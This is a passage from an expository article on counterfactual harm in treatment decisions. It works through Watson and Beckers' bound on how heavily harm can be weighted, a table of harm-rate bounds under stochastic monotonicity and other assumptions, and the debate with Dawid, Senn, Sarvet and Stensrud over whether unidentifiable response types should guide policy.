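Even people who accept the extra weight may think it useless in practice, because the harm rate is usually unknown. Watson and Beckers address this complaint and leave the ethical dispute aside. They point out that a planner can justify treatment without knowing the harm rate, as long as its upper limit is low enough. The largest λ at which treatment is certain to be justified is

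λ* = average effect / upper limit on the harm rate.

For the severe patients, this is the one third found earlier.

Their case study uses the same trial results as Mueller and Pearl's example, 49 percent recovery with treatment and 21 percent without it, but different data from outside the trial. In those outside data, 28 percent of people take the treatment and recover, 42 percent take it and don't recover, 14 percent recover without it, and 16 percent neither take it nor recover. The planner counts harm three times as much as benefit, so λ is 2. Since the average effect in the trial is 0.28, treatment requires a harm rate below 0.28/2, or 14 percent.

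| Data and assumptions | Share helped | Share hurt | λ* | Decision at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 28% to 49% | 0 to 21% | 1.33 | Undecided |
| Trial and outside data | 28% to 44% | 0 to 16% | 1.75 | Undecided |
| The same, and treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery | 28% to 39.5% | 0 to 11.5% | 2.44 | Treat |
| The same, and treatment never hurts anyone | 28% | 0 | No limit | Treat |

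The assumption in the third row, which Watson and Beckers call stochastic monotonicity, allows a patient to be harmed through bad luck. Treatment may raise a patient's chance of recovery from 50 to 60 percent, yet the patient may fail to recover when they would have recovered untreated. The earlier test of the assumption that no one is harmed also applies here. The recovery rate outside the trial, 42 percent, lies between the trial's two rates, so the data are consistent with stochastic monotonicity but cannot confirm it.

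At the clinic, assuming stochastic monotonicity would lower the largest possible harm rate among severe patients from 30 to 20 percent, using only the trial data. The permissible extra weight on harm would rise from one third to one half. A physician who counts harm double would still have no clear answer, because that is an extra weight of one.

Dawid and Senn give an example in which the data place the harm rate between 0 and 12 percent, to show that extra data need not identify it. Watson and Beckers use the same example against them. The average effect is 28 percentage points, so λ* is 2.33, and treatment is justified even if harm counts three times as much as benefit.

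The harm rate also means something different when outcomes depend partly on luck, because even a treatment that does nothing can have a positive harm rate. Suppose every patient has a 30 percent chance of recovery with or without a sugar pill, and the two outcomes are independent. Then 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent of patients, would recover only without the pill and count as harmed, while another 21 percent would recover only with it and count as helped. Watson and Beckers suggest that a planner could take the harm rate of such an ineffective treatment into account when choosing λ. They consider a λ chosen for fixed outcomes too strict when outcomes are partly random. Gelman and Mikhaeil make a similar complaint about the revolvers, where all the harm comes from luck.

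### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides judge the decision from different points in time. Before treatment, every severe patient has the same 40 percent chance of recovery with the treatment and 30 percent chance without it. Dawid and Senn, and Sarvet and Stensrud, hold that a physician has only this comparison to go on and that it is enough to decide. Those who weight harm more heavily also consider how the treatment will have affected each patient. In population B, 300 of every 1,000 treated patients will fail to recover because of the treatment, and a physician who counts harm double would withhold it to prevent that, accepting 100 fewer recoveries overall.

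They also disagree about the statistician's role. Koch and colleagues think that decision makers should choose the utility, possibly for ethical or legal reasons, and that the statistician should find the best decision under it. Sarvet and Stensrud, in a passage that Koch and colleagues quote, object that basing public policy on response types "coerces conformity to an unverifiable metaphysics". Patients who do not believe in response types would be subject to decisions based on them.

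If a test could identify the 300 patients in population B, both sides would leave them untreated, because the CATE in that group would be negative. They disagree about whether those patients should affect the decision when nobody can identify them.
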